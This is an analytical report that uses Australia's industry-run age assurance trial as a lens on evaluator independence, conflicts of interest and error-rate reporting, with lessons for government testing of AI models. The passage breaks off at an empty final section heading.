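# Government technology trials run by industry consortia as a model for AI safety testing

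## What an industry-run government trial is and how to read one

An industry-run government trial is a test of a technology that a government commissions or relies on, but that industry designs or carries out. Industry here means companies, their trade bodies, or firms that earn their living from the sector. Sometimes several organisations share the work as a consortium under one agreement. Such trials have tested software that estimates a web user's age, cameras that look for known offenders in a shop, and self-driving cars. Their results can influence laws, licences and regulators' guidance.

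The same arrangement is now taking shape for advanced AI models. Several governments have set up AI institutes to test these models, and the institutes depend on the companies that make them for access and for much of the knowledge of how to test. Earlier trials can therefore inform how governments should design the institutes.

### Why governments turn to industry

A regulator rarely has what it needs to test a new technology. Companies own the products, and they usually also control the data and test sites and employ the engineers who understand the products. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues find that this holds for AI, where much of the expertise and data for building tests is in the private sector.

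Governments also rely on outside testers because they are short of money and staff. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, examined the wider practice in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). American agencies let private bodies check imported food, children's products and medical devices because the number of products is growing and agency budgets are not. Those programmes check products against an existing rule. A trial held before there is a rule gives the people running it more control, because whoever writes the method also decides, for the time being, what "works" means.

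Governments may also turn to industry because time is short. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which examined ways of establishing a person's age online, was scheduled to begin in November 2024 and deliver its final report by the end of June 2025. Companies had three weeks in January to volunteer their products. That schedule left too little time to build a public laboratory. Thurnherr and colleagues would likewise give the job of developing a test to whoever can do it fastest when harm may be near and no adequate test exists.

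Governments can instead build the capacity to run tests themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), a comparison of nine audit regimes in high-risk industries, recommends that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical tests of AI models. It estimates that this could require hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US. Reliance on industry is therefore partly the result of budget decisions made some years before a test is needed.

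### Six roles in a trial

"Industry-run" is a loose term, because a trial involves several jobs and industry may do one or all of them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what is made public and how people interpret it. In other fields, different parties hold these powers. Six questions, which apply to every case below, identify who holds each one.

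- Who pays? In the American programmes that ACUS studied, the regulated company generally hires and pays its own assessor. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before 2008, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. The invoice for the trial itself is only part of the matter. An evaluator on a government contract may still need the tested companies as customers next year.
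- Who writes the method? This covers the choice of test subjects, the conditions, the measures and the pass mark. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, separate the power to set these rules from the lesser power to contribute material within them. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise.
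- Who supplies the products, the data and the site? The supplier decides which version the evaluator sees and how deeply. For AI models, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, and companies frequently update a system without giving access for a fresh assessment.
- Who runs the test? The international standard for biometric tests, meaning tests of systems that recognise people by face, fingerprint or voice, already divides this job. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) distinguishes the experimenter, who designs and analyses the test, from the administrator who performs it and the observer who records the data. These titles describe tasks. They leave open who employs the people.
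- Who may change the report? A right to correct factual errors is harmless and often useful. A right to strike out findings is something else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early AI audits in which the developer of an "external" assessment chose and financed the assessor, set the scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds a quieter route, a developer's control over the evaluator's notes and records.
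- Who decides what follows? ACUS holds that an agency may delegate technical tasks but remains responsible for the regulatory outcome, and so has a duty to oversee the assessors. That duty is hard to discharge if the agency lacks the staff to notice a poor test, which may be why it went to industry in the first place.

Adan and colleagues group these powers under two headings: design authority, over what the evaluator tests and how, and infrastructure authority, over the computers, data, funding and model access the test uses. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects they studied, no evaluators with design authority but without infrastructure authority were more than partly independent. The sample is small and comes from one region, but the mechanism is easy to see, since an evaluator who has written an excellent method can still need somebody's permission to use it again.

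### Conflict of interest, and independence from whom

Medicine has argued about company money for decades, and its definition of a conflict of interest is more useful here than asking whether people are honest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as income or career, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as the integrity of research. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anybody, so a person who has one may be entirely upright.

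The National Academies cite research suggesting that even small gifts may sway a recipient's decisions without the recipient being aware of it. In a technology trial, incentives would probably have their influence through choices that nobody would call dishonest, such as whom to recruit, whether to count a failed attempt, and when to let a company fix a fault and try again.

People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that critics should judge their work, not their finances. The National Academies' two main answers are that most people affected by a decision cannot judge its validity, and that those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. The first answer is especially strong here, because a government that could easily check the result would hardly have needed the trial. The reply still has some merit, because if the evaluator publishes its method and raw results, outsiders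 can at least check the analysis, and who the evaluator is matters less.

A claim of independence should also specify whom the evaluator is independent of, which could be the government that commissioned the test, the providers whose products it tests, both or neither. The Age Check Certification Scheme, the British certification firm that led the Australian trial, stated in its report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), that it was fully independent of the commissioning department and the regulators, naming each one. It also described its account as free from commercial bias. That claim needs separate evidence because a certification firm's customers are usually the providers.

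Independence from government is still worth having, because a minister who has already announced a policy has much the same stake in a trial's result as a company that has already built the product. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, asked researchers who had run trials on smoking, nutrition and similar subjects whether funders had tried to suppress their findings. Only 104 researchers replied, half of those approached, so the survey is a poor guide to how common such pressure is. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the survey, explains that agencies that advise on policy or run the programme under test have a stake in the result. It cites the survey as a reason not to put blind faith in government-funded research.

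### Feasibility, a named product, and live use

Trials also differ in purpose. A feasibility test checks whether a technology can do the job. A product test checks whether a particular version of one company's system does it. A test in live use examines what happens when real staff use that system on the public.

The Australian trial was a feasibility trial, meant to establish whether age assurance technologies are "technically feasible and operationally deployable". The Age Check Certification Scheme stated that it had not set out to test whether every product works as claimed. The firm reasoned that it needed to test only a sample of products to confirm that age estimation works. That reasoning is sound for the feasibility question, but a finding that the technology can work doesn't show whether a particular product does.

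Product tests are limited too, because what they can show depends on their setting. The biometric standard distinguishes three types. In a technology evaluation, the experimenter runs algorithms on samples, such as photographs, that someone collected beforehand. In a scenario evaluation, recruited volunteers use the whole system in a mock-up of the real application. An operational evaluation measures performance in one specific place with the people who actually use the system. Stored samples are popular because, as ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2007), an older part of the same standard, explains, they yield large volumes of comparisons that indicate an algorithm's basic power to tell people apart. But they don't reproduce conditions on the day, such as queues, bad lighting or a bored operator. The 2021 part also excludes from its scope people who deliberately try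 to defeat the system, who may be a good share of the fifteen-year-olds facing an online age check.

This problem is called external validity. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that work together on AI testing, describes it as whether results under test conditions generalise to real ones. Kalkar and colleagues propose a formal rule for AI that a finding should not automatically apply to another setting, group of users or jurisdiction, and that a new version needs a new review. Under that rule, even a good result in live use is evidence only about the place where it was obtained. A bad result does not show that the technology is unworkable, since the operator may have configured the system wrongly.

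### False positives, false negatives and thresholds

The most important setting is the threshold. Most of these systems produce a number, such as an estimated age or a score for how alike two faces are, and someone chooses the value at which that number becomes a yes or a no.

Suppose 100 people try to enter a website for adults, 60 of them adults and 40 under 18. Software estimates each person's age from a photograph and admits anyone whose estimate reaches the threshold. An under-age visitor it admits is a false positive, and an adult it turns away is a false negative. The figures below are invented.

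| Threshold (estimated age) | Under-18s admitted, of 40 | False positive rate | Adults refused, of 60 | False negative rate | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8 | 20% | 6 | 10% | 86 |
| 21 | 2 | 5% | 18 | 30% | 80 |
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 36 | 60% | 64 |

The software is the same in every row. Raising the threshold keeps more children out but turns more adults away, a relationship ISO/IEC calls the detection error trade-off. Changing the threshold cannot improve both rates at once; that requires better software or a further check. In facial recognition the positive result is an alert, so a false positive flags the wrong person and a false negative misses a wanted person. In a test for a dangerous ability in an AI model, a false negative is a model that has the ability but passes as harmless.

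Which row is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which is not an engineering question. The Age Check Certification Scheme called the acceptable level of accuracy a policy question and did not set one. But someone has to pick a threshold before a test can produce error rates, and if the provider picks it, the provider has provisionally chosen who bears the harm from mistakes.

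A buffer eases the trade-off by requiring some people to show identification. The site admits anyone who looks 21 or over, refuses anyone who looks under 18, and asks the people in between for a document. In the example, 18 people fall in between, 12 adults and 6 minors. If the document check never errs, the site admits only 2 minors and refuses only 6 adults, which combines the better false positive rate of the second row with the better false negative rate of the first. A report that gives only the final error rates omits how many people had to show identification.

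The last column, overall accuracy, is the figure most likely to appear in a headline and the least useful, because it depends on the mix of adults and minors tested. If the same software checked 90 adults and 10 minors at the threshold of 18, with both error rates unchanged, it would refuse 9 adults and admit 2 minors. Accuracy would rise from 86% to 89% even though the software had not improved. Small groups also make the error rates uncertain. Two minors admitted out of 40 is a rate of 5%, but with the usual 95% margin of error, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. A reader therefore needs both error rates, the threshold used and the number of people in each group.

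## Australia's age assurance trial: who ran it and who oversaw it

The Australian government paid for the Age Assurance Technology Trial, but a group of companies designed it, ran it and wrote the report. The British firm that led the group, the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), makes its money by testing and certifying the kind of product on trial. Its findings may still be right, but anyone relying on them needs to know what was done to keep the firm's commercial interests from affecting its conclusions.

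### Tender and cost

The government announced the trial on 1 May 2024. Officials told a Senate hearing that the communications department would manage it and an outside expert would do the technical tests (How, *Age verification trial tests to be outsourced*). The tender ran from 10 September to 8 October. The public notice, AusTender's *Age Assurance Technology Trial 2024* (2024), divided the work between technologies that check whether a user is 18 or over, for pornography and other restricted content, and technologies that establish age between 13 and 16, for social media accounts. The department expected the winner to use a method that others could repeat and to work "in an independent manner", but the notice did not specify whom the winner had to be independent of.

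ACCS won the tender in November. The Department of Infrastructure's announcement, *Tender awarded for Australian Government's age assurance trial*, described ACCS as leading a "consortium of industry experts" and presented the trial as a collaboration between the government and technology providers. InnovationAus' *Age verification tech trial results still six months away* quoted an official who called ACCS a world leader in its field, and noted that the firm had run similar trials for retail and hospitality in 2021.

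The choice was understandable, since ACCS had also measured age assurance technologies for Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulators of communications and data protection. A firm with no ties to the sector would have had to learn the subject within the project's eight months.

The government set aside A$6.5 million for the trial in its 2024–25 budget, according to the Department of Social Services. That sum also covered research on consumers' attitudes, so only part of it went to ACCS's contract. Neither the tender notice nor the award announcement gives the contract's value.

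### The companies and their jobs

ACCS is the trading name of AVID Certification Services Ltd, a company registered in England. Its main partner in the trial was KJR, an Australian software-testing consultancy. The table combines the organisation chart from *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025) with the planned division of the budget from *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B Methodology & Ethics* (2025), both published by ACCS.

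| Work package | Leads | Their organisations | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, ethics and impartiality | George Billinge | Illuminate Tech | 5% |
| Design of the evaluation | Dinindu Koliya Wedanage, Asad Ali | Koliya Group, Illuminate Tech | 22% |
| Recruitment, stakeholders and communications | Iain Corby | SafetyTech Limited | 18% |
| Testing | Mark Pedersen, Kelvin Ross | KJR | 36% |
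| Reporting | Rhianne Kiddle | ACCS | 14% |
| Project management and finance | Nicola Elkin, Keith Robinson | ACCS | 5% |

Tony Allen, the chief executive of ACCS, directed the project. Andrew Hammond, general manager of KJR, was deputy director and chaired the Scientific and Technical Advisory Cell, which designed the test protocols, chose the performance measures and approved the testing plans. Some of the cell's members came from outside the delivery team, but Hammond chaired it while his company, KJR, carried out the tests.

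The department had to approve the evaluation proposal before testing could begin, and it held monthly contract meetings with the team. The providers dealt with the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS). Each signed the firm's *Participation Agreement* (2025), and the department was not a party to that contract. The government paid and decided what followed, the providers supplied the products, and the consortium wrote the method, ran the tests and drafted the report.

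### Commercial ties to the providers

The trial team published its members' declared interests in the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Conflict of Interest register*. Allen's entry states that ACCS specialises in testing and certification for age assurance companies. In response, the register states that ACCS publishes a list of its clients and that the trial was open to all organisations, not only those clients.

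Open entry reduces the risk of favouritism between providers, but ACCS still has a financial interest in the sector as a whole. A favourable result, followed by a legal duty to check ages, would create demand for certificates, whereas few companies would pay to certify a technology that a government trial had just found unworkable. This interest matters even if ACCS did not distort any measurements.

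The project plan proposed to recruit providers from ACCS's clients and the members of the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), the sector's trade body, as well as from companies already in touch with the department. Each provider had to supply a practice statement describing its system and what it could do, which then guided the tests. This requirement also gave existing clients a small head start. ACCS noted in the plan that its certified clients would already have a statement, while others might have to write theirs during the trial.

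In its methodology volume, ACCS wrote that the next step was to develop "a formal certification scheme for regulated sectors", from which it could profit. Although ACCS had disclaimed any policy recommendations in the main report, Allen made one in a letter to the government on 9 August 2025, which accompanied the final report. He recommended a government-led programme to certify products and audit them in live use, and offered officials a briefing on a "practical roadmap" for it. The Minister for Communications later released the letter under freedom of information law.

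There is a reasonable case for such a programme, because ACCS did not test every product in the same way and a platform choosing a supplier would need further evidence. Allen also proposed using Australia's existing standards system, in which other certifiers could compete for the work. But ACCS would have competed as the firm that had run the national trial, and it describes itself in the main report as the world's leading independent body of its kind for age assurance.

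ACCS evaluated products partly against ISO/IEC 27566-1, an international standard for age assurance that was still in its final draft, and found that the systems broadly followed it. *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, earlier ACCS research published by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, explored how a headline measure of accuracy might correspond to the levels of confidence that drafters of international standards had proposed. Using a standard makes it harder for a tester to invent criteria that suit the products. However, the more weight a government gives to a standard, the more business there is for firms that certify against it.

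Iain Corby's position was more awkward than Allen's. Corby led the work on recruitment and stakeholders, and his company, SafetyTech Limited, also supplied him to the AVPA as its executive director. The register, for which the team's first entries were due by 31 January 2025, lists that post as current, with no start or end date. He was also secretary general of euCONSENT, which has a system of reusable digital tokens that record the result of an age check. The project plan named that system as an example of what the trial should examine.

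The team confined Corby, the trade association's director, to stakeholder engagement and excluded him from testing any product. It also barred him from taking part in any submission by euCONSENT. These restrictions were real, but he still helped run the trial. Stakeholder engagement took 18% of the planned budget and included recruiting the providers, collecting their practice statements and finding people to try the products. Corby also sat on the five-member Project Board, which met every two weeks.

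The AVPA welcomed the preliminary findings. Biometric Update's *AVPA laud findings from age assurance tech trial* quoted the association's co-chair as saying that they provided "a strong endorsement" of the sector's capabilities. ACCS had insisted that the trial endorsed no particular technology, but a favourable finding about the whole sector was as useful to a trade body as praise for any one member.

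George Billinge, who led the work on ethics and impartiality, declared in the register that Illuminate Tech advised Project DefAI, a publicly funded British project that the AVPA and ACCS delivered together. So the firm that led the trial and the trade association of the companies it was testing were partners on another project. This partnership appears only in Billinge's entry, not in Allen's or Corby's. Billinge also declared interests on both sides of the age assurance debate. He listed workshops for a provider of digital identity and age checks, and membership of an online dating association, some of whose members had opposed age assurance requirements in Britain.

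### What the Statement of Impartiality covers

ACCS claimed to be independent of the department and the regulators, including the eSafety Commissioner (the online safety regulator), in a Statement of Impartiality at the end of its main report. The statement does not name any provider or trade body, including the AVPA.

ACCS mentions commercial influence only in the last paragraph, where it writes that "this independence" enables it to give an account free from political, commercial or institutional bias. But "this independence" refers to independence from the government, which has no bearing on whether a firm's customers influence it. ACCS also states that it neither sought nor received approval for its findings or wording from any government body or "external organisation", which would cover providers and the AVPA. However, the AVPA's executive director was on the Project Board, so he could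 have influenced the findings from inside the trial.

Providers in the Age Assurance Technology Trial saw some results early. Its timetable set aside 22 April to 23 May 2025 for sharing provisional results with them and letting them correct errors. This fact-checking doesn't amount to approval, but readers can judge its effect only if they can see what changed.

The trial was also less independent of the government than the statement suggests. The project plan required the department to clear the preliminary report for publication, and listed the department and the eSafety Commissioner among the "clearances that are required" for the final one. The Commissioner's office raised points about the draft preliminary report for the team to address. In his August letter, Allen thanked the minister's office and the department for their "careful supervision". During testing, the department also led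 a delegation to an age assurance summit in Amsterdam, and ACCS and KJR were due to appear at its briefings, according to Biometric Update's *Age Assurance Technology Trial solidifies list of participants, adds Google*.

None of these documents shows that the department changed a finding, and a client can clear a report for publication without changing one. The advisory board asked about this in April 2025. Allen replied that the department funded the trial, but the team worked independently within a remit and method agreed at the start, and regular reporting kept it accountable. That fairly describes a normal government contract, but it is a weaker claim than "full independence".

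The *LOG 132 Document Set* (2025) from eSafety, the regulator, contains a prepared answer to "How independent was the trial?" under the heading "Difficult Questions". The answer was that ACCS ran the trial, the department funded it, eSafety did not lead it, and ACCS was an accredited body with a mechanism to protect impartiality. The passage on accreditation closely follows the wording on the trial's website.

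### Accreditation and the impartiality panel

ACCS is accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products. According to *An impartial approach*, a page on the Age Assurance Technology Trial's website, this accreditation requires a mechanism for safeguarding impartiality, and ACCS uses an independent panel.

Accreditation has some value because it means an outside body has examined how a certifier works. However, ACCS explained that it had not carried out formal ISO/IEC 17065 conformity assessments in the trial, and that nobody should read the results as certification. The accreditation is therefore direct evidence of how ACCS issues certificates, but only indirect evidence of how it ran a feasibility trial for a government. The standard also exists for firms whose clients pay them to check their products, so accreditation cannot show that a firm has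 no such clients.

The panel could have filled part of the gap. Under the plan, it would consider the proposal, the project plan and the final report, and the team would produce impartiality reports at the start, middle and end. The main report's organisation chart shows an ACCS Impartiality Committee but does not name its members. Only the first of the three impartiality reports appears in *Publications*, the list of documents on the Age Assurance Technology Trial's website.

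Some of the middle report's content is known from *Stakeholder Advisory Board Minutes* (Burgess, 2025), which covers the meeting of 29 April 2025. Billinge told the board that the report had identified two new risks. One was the team's relationship with eSafety, and the two sides signed a memorandum setting boundaries. The other was a lack of transparency in the selection of providers, so the team introduced criteria such as technical readiness and the time needed to integrate a product. These were sensible responses. The ties to the AVPA and to ACCS's clients were not among the new risks, presumably because the team thought the declarations in the register had dealt with them.

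### The ethics committee and the academic reviewer

All seven people whom ACCS named as members of the trial's ethics committee worked for the organisations delivering the trial or advising it, which makes it hard to accept ACCS's description of the committee as independent. Billinge, who chaired it, led a work package. Ali, who helped design the evaluation, and Kiddle, who led the reporting, were also members. The safeguarding lead, the cultural adviser and the secretary are listed among KJR's staff elsewhere in the same volume. The seventh member, Lyn Nicholson, was the trial's lawyer.

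The committee did useful work for the children who took part. It reviewed how schools obtained consent, oversaw the deletion of data after a consent error, and found that some providers' privacy notices did not match Australian legal expectations. People who know a project well can be good at catching such problems, but they are less well placed to judge their colleagues' conflicts of interest, which was also part of the committee's job. When Billinge's declaration came up, he and Ali stood aside. The other members decided in February 2025 that what he had declared might be an apparent conflict but was not an actual one, and they took no further action.

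Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, was less closely tied to the project. ACCS wrote that he had independently validated the trial's "approach, methodology and testing", and the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Project Faqs* called him an independent reviewer of its testing. Walsh's own statement, which ACCS printed in both volumes, is narrower and concerns the evaluation proposal. He praised the proposal's comprehensive criteria and commitment to open reporting. He had asked the team to pay attention to combinations of methods, the number of people tested from minority groups and material suitable for children, and was satisfied with the changes. He concluded that the trial "looks set to deliver high quality results".

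That was a favourable opinion of a plan, given before there were results to review. The project plan also called for Walsh or his university to review the preliminary and final reports, but the statement ACCS printed in August 2025 was still the one about the proposal. According to the April minutes, the team told the board that Walsh had led the sample size calculations, and the project plan calls him "Chief Scientist". If the minutes are right, he had contributed to the proposal he reviewed.

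Walsh declared research funding from several sources, including Google.org, Google's charitable arm, for a project on recommender systems. According to the register, this was not a real conflict. Google took part in the trial, but the declared project had nothing to do with age checks. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objected that the trial had only one peer reviewer and that the trial team had appointed him. The objection is sound but limited. To get an outside check on the results, the commissioning department could have chosen the reviewers itself and published their reviews.

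### The advisory board, its departures and the DIGI complaint

The Stakeholder Advisory Board had the broadest range of outside views. Jon Rouse, a former police officer and a specialist in online child protection at Monash University, chaired it. The register lists his involvement with organisations that publicly supported age assurance, and the space for any action taken is blank.

ACCS's final list has 20 members besides the chair. Meta and Snap, whose services would have to apply age limits, each had a seat, as did the games industry's association and the Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), which represents large technology platforms. Many of the others worked in child protection or online safety. Electronic Frontiers Australia, represented by its chair, John Pane, was the only digital rights group.

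The board was advisory. Under the project plan, it could consider the final report but not edit it. However, ACCS credits board members with prompting more realistic attempts to get round the checks and with pressing for a formal child safeguarding policy.

At the April meeting, Ben Au of Snap asked for the interim report, which the team had earlier promised to show the board. Allen answered that he had decided not to release it because an election was under way and he wanted to avoid confusion over incomplete findings. He offered instead to present the structure and emerging findings at the next meeting. Caution during an election campaign is defensible, but the project director, rather than the board's chair, decided what the board could see.

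At the same meeting, Pane raised a legal concern. The team was asking for several kinds of consent together, and was not seeking separate, express consent to collect details of ethnicity and First Nations status, which Australian privacy law treats as sensitive information. Allen replied that the trial was not collecting personally identifiable information, but agreed that the lawyers should confirm the position. Others agreed that the approach needed review, and Corby promised to consult the lawyers again.

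Pane later criticised the trial in public. Biometric Update's *AATT advisory board member critiques age assurance trial with hyperbole* quoted him as calling the board "stacked" with online safety and child safety representatives and short of privacy experts. Electronic Frontiers Australia also objected to the preliminary finding that there were no substantial technological limitations, because the data to check it was not public. Biometric Update replied that the data was not public yet. The trial did publish datasets later, as the reply suggested, but the objection was still fair because the headline finding had circulated before anyone outside the trial could test it.

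According to the Free Speech Union of Australia, Pane and other members resigned in protest. The group also says the remaining members approved the report, which the board had no power to do, so its account is not careful. ACCS's list of members, published in August 2025, still includes Pane but not Tim Levy of Qoria, a child-safety software company, who had attended the April meeting. At that meeting, Levy doubted that the trial would reflect what happens in practice, when children press their parents to help them past a restriction. The team answered that conflicts of consent between parents and children were outside the scope of a technical trial. When Pane left, the board lost its only member from a digital rights group.

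DIGI, which represents the large technology platforms, lodged a complaint midway through the trial. Biometric Update's *Group repping Big Tech lodged complaint about Australia's age assurance trial* discussed the complaint as a matter of accuracy and interests, and urged readers to see it in the context of the platforms' wider legal position. Providers stood to gain customers from a finding that age checks work, while the platforms stood to bear the cost of the age limits that the government was already planning. DIGI also had a representative on the board. Its motive does not settle whether its complaint was right. The trial's own register lists both ACCS's sales to providers and Corby's post at their trade association.

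## Australia's age assurance trial: what it measured and what it published

ACCS collected evidence on 48 providers, starting with what each company declared about its own product and ending, for some, with tests on people. The most important tests for the government's plans were of facial age estimation, in which software estimates a person's age from a photograph. If the software makes few enough mistakes, a platform can use it on millions of users without asking them for identity documents.

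### Practice statements and interviews

Each provider first described its product in its practice statement, including how the product handled personal data. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme, before testing the trial team reviewed each statement and revised it with the provider where necessary. If a provider supplied no statement, the team relied on an interview and public information such as the company's website.

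The team published a summary of each interview only after the provider had agreed to it. It also compared each practice statement with the provider's website and privacy policy, and found some marketing that went beyond the evidence. A few companies corrected their websites as a result.

These documents and interviews were also the main evidence on privacy and security. The team did not run penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, and did not fully validate any provider's security. The headline finding that data handling was "robust, appropriate and secure" therefore rests largely on what the companies wrote and told interviewers. For the most part, the trial did not check whether companies delete each photograph, and users have no way to check this themselves.

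Another headline finding was that provider claims "have been independently validated" against the project's criteria. In the body of the main report, the Age Check Certification Scheme explains that practice statements from providers with mature products fairly reflected what the products could do, though some statements had needed clarifying or developing during the trial. A statement that evaluators have helped to revise is likely to match what they observe. The firm also warned that it had not set out to test whether every product works as claimed. The headline is consistent with that warning only if "validated" means that the descriptions were fair, which is much less than most readers would take it to mean.

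The trial team was more candid in the disclaimer to its reports on individual products. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025), for example, covers Rigr AI, a company that sells facial age estimation software. The report's disclaimer says that the findings draw on self-declared information, interviews and test results that participants submitted, and that the team had not fully verified every claim.

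### Schools, stored photographs and mystery shoppers

The team tested products in 11 schools across five states and territories, with about 1,250 to 1,300 participants. The schools included government and independent, urban and regional ones, but none was in New South Wales, the most populous state. After a briefing, pupils opened a test website, entered their details and tried the product the team had assigned them. They had no particular reason to cheat, unlike a 15-year-old who wants to keep a social media account.

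Mystery shoppers tested the products while posing as ordinary customers. ACCS counted at least 350 to 400 of these test cases, some of which involved disguises, altered lighting or adults pretending to be under-age users. The Free Speech Union of Australia, the campaign group that criticised the trial's peer review, found that three of the six most mature age estimation systems had no mystery shopper study and that a fourth had only 25 participants.

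Most of the age estimation results came from stored photographs. The team assembled more than 1,100 selfies of people aged 14 to 23, added pictures from the schools and sent them automatically to each provider's software. By the Free Speech Union's count, these photographs produced 23,040 of the 28,514 age estimation results in the published data, while 4,728 came from schools and 746 from mystery shoppers.

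The Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS) described the mix differently in *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025), writing that the tests used a combined group of pupils and mystery shoppers and that most samples came from schools. The stored set included pupils' photographs, so the two accounts partly overlap. But pupils' photographs cannot explain the more than 4,500 results for people aged 19 and over in the main table for the age limit of 16.

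The 28,514 results also come from far fewer people. Rigr AI's software processed 2,349 stored images, and ten runs of a set that size would account for the entire batch. The Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025) used the same words to describe the stored set in its report on another provider, Verifymy, which suggests that the companies received much the same images.

The Free Speech Union objects that the origin of the selfies is unclear. If they came from a public collection, providers could have trained their software on them, which would have inflated the results. The group has not shown that this happened, but ACCS could have settled the question by documenting where the selfies came from.

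### Attempts to fool the software

For the spoofing checks, testers uploaded still photographs instead of live selfies, covered parts of their faces and submitted blurred or altered pictures. ACCS's general description of the method also mentions deepfakes, masks and pre-recorded video. Allen had outlined more ambitious plans in November 2024, according to Biometric Update's *ACCS's Tony Allen breaks down Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial*. The plans for age verification included more than 4,000 genuine, fake and altered identity documents, as well as injection attacks, in which an attacker bypasses the camera and feeds images directly into the software.

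For facial age estimation, ACCS mostly listed each provider's defences. It did not report how often each kind of attack succeeded, so readers cannot check its conclusion that the systems showed "robust resilience" to known attacks. Rigr AI's software had no defences of its own and did not reliably flag an AI-generated picture. The evaluators recommended more tests against AI-generated images, but still gave the software the top score of 9 for technology readiness, which measures how close a product is to full commercial use.

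Very poor lighting, slow internet connections and compliance with the law were outside the scope of the trial.

### Results for an age limit of 16

The table gives the combined results of six providers' software with the threshold set at exactly 16. ACCS published the figures in Part D.

| True age | Tests | Passed as 16 or over | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25.24% | 74.76% |
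| 13 | 1,245 | 38.31% | 61.69% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59.37% | 40.63% |
| 15 | 374 | 73.26% | 26.74% |
| 16 | 770 | 86.10% | 13.90% |
| 17 | 901 | 91.34% | 8.66% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 97.58% | 2.42% |
| 19 | 2,084 | 93.71% | 6.29% |
| 20 | 1,174 | 96.00% | 4.00% |
| 21 and over | 1,321 | 98.56% | 1.44% |

With this setting, the software passed nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds, most 14-year-olds and a quarter of children under 13. It also refused about one in seven 16-year-olds. Mistakes near the limit are unavoidable, but these mostly involved passing children who were too young, because the software tended to overestimate young teenagers' ages.

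The figure for 15-year-olds, the group just below the limit, comes from the smallest sample in the table. If all 374 tests involved different children, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way. But Rigr AI's run of the stored photographs included only 79 pictures of 15-year-olds, and if other providers received the same ones, the true margin could be closer to 10 points. Even with that margin, well over half of 15-year-olds passed. The margin of error that ACCS printed in its table is for the average error in years, not the share of people who passed.

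ACCS left two providers out of the table for "consistent poor performance", saying they would have unfairly skewed the results. That is defensible if the aim is to find out whether the best available software works. But ACCS did not name the two providers in the table or show the figures with them included, so a reader can't tell whether the exclusion raised or lowered them. Including the two providers would raise the false positive rate if their software passes almost everyone, and lower it if their software refuses almost everyone near the limit.

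The share of 15-year-olds who passed as 16 in school tests varied widely by product. The Free Speech Union of Australia used the Age Assurance Technology Trial's reports on five providers and found that the share ranged from 56% for Yoti, a British digital identity company, to 87% for Privately, whose software runs on the user's own device. The trial reported only 9% for Rigr AI, but Rigr AI's software also refused 64% of the 16-year-olds.

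### What a buffer changes and what it costs

ACCS would object to judging the technology on that table alone. It wrote that testing whether age estimation can enforce an exact age limit, without accepting a margin of error or adding a buffer, is "a fundamental misunderstanding". This objection is reasonable, because a sensible platform would send users who look close to 16 for a second check. ACCS recommended granting access only to people whose estimated age is at least two or three years above the limit, or about 19 for a limit of 16.

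It did not publish combined results with such a buffer, but its table is enough for a rough estimate. Suppose the 15-year-olds' average age was 15 and a half and the software's estimates followed a bell curve. A pass rate of 73% and an average error of 3.02 years would fit a curve centred on about 17.8, with a standard deviation of 2.9 years. On that curve, about a third of 15-year-olds would still pass with the threshold at 19. The same calculation for 16-year-olds suggests that about 55% would be estimated as under 19 and need another way to prove their age.

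This estimate is crude because it treats six different products as one, and the best of them would do better. But it suggests that a three-year buffer would reduce the problem by about half. On the same assumptions, reducing the share of 15-year-olds who pass to just 5% would require a threshold of around 23, and almost every 16-year-old would then need the second check.

Rigr AI's measured results show a similar drawback. Its software tended to underestimate the ages of older teenagers and young adults, which had much the same effect as a buffer. With stored photographs and the threshold at 16, it passed only 8.86% of 15-year-olds, but it refused 75.82% of 16-year-olds, 66.08% of 17-year-olds and 44.89% of 18-year-olds. The second check usually requires an identity document, and ACCS acknowledged that younger users, recent migrants and First Nations people are less likely to have one.

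ACCS overstated how quickly errors fall as users' ages move away from the age limit. It wrote that errors become negligible two or three years on either side of the limit, and that software reliably rejects 11- and 12-year-olds when the limit is 13. In its own table for that limit, the software passed 46.9% of 11-year-olds and 62.89% of 12-year-olds.

Its argument for a threshold of 19 has a separate flaw. ACCS based the recommendation on the age from which at least 95% of users pass when the threshold is 16. That statistic reflects how often the software turns away people who are old enough, so it cannot be used to estimate how many children a higher threshold would keep out.

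### Where the text and the tables disagree

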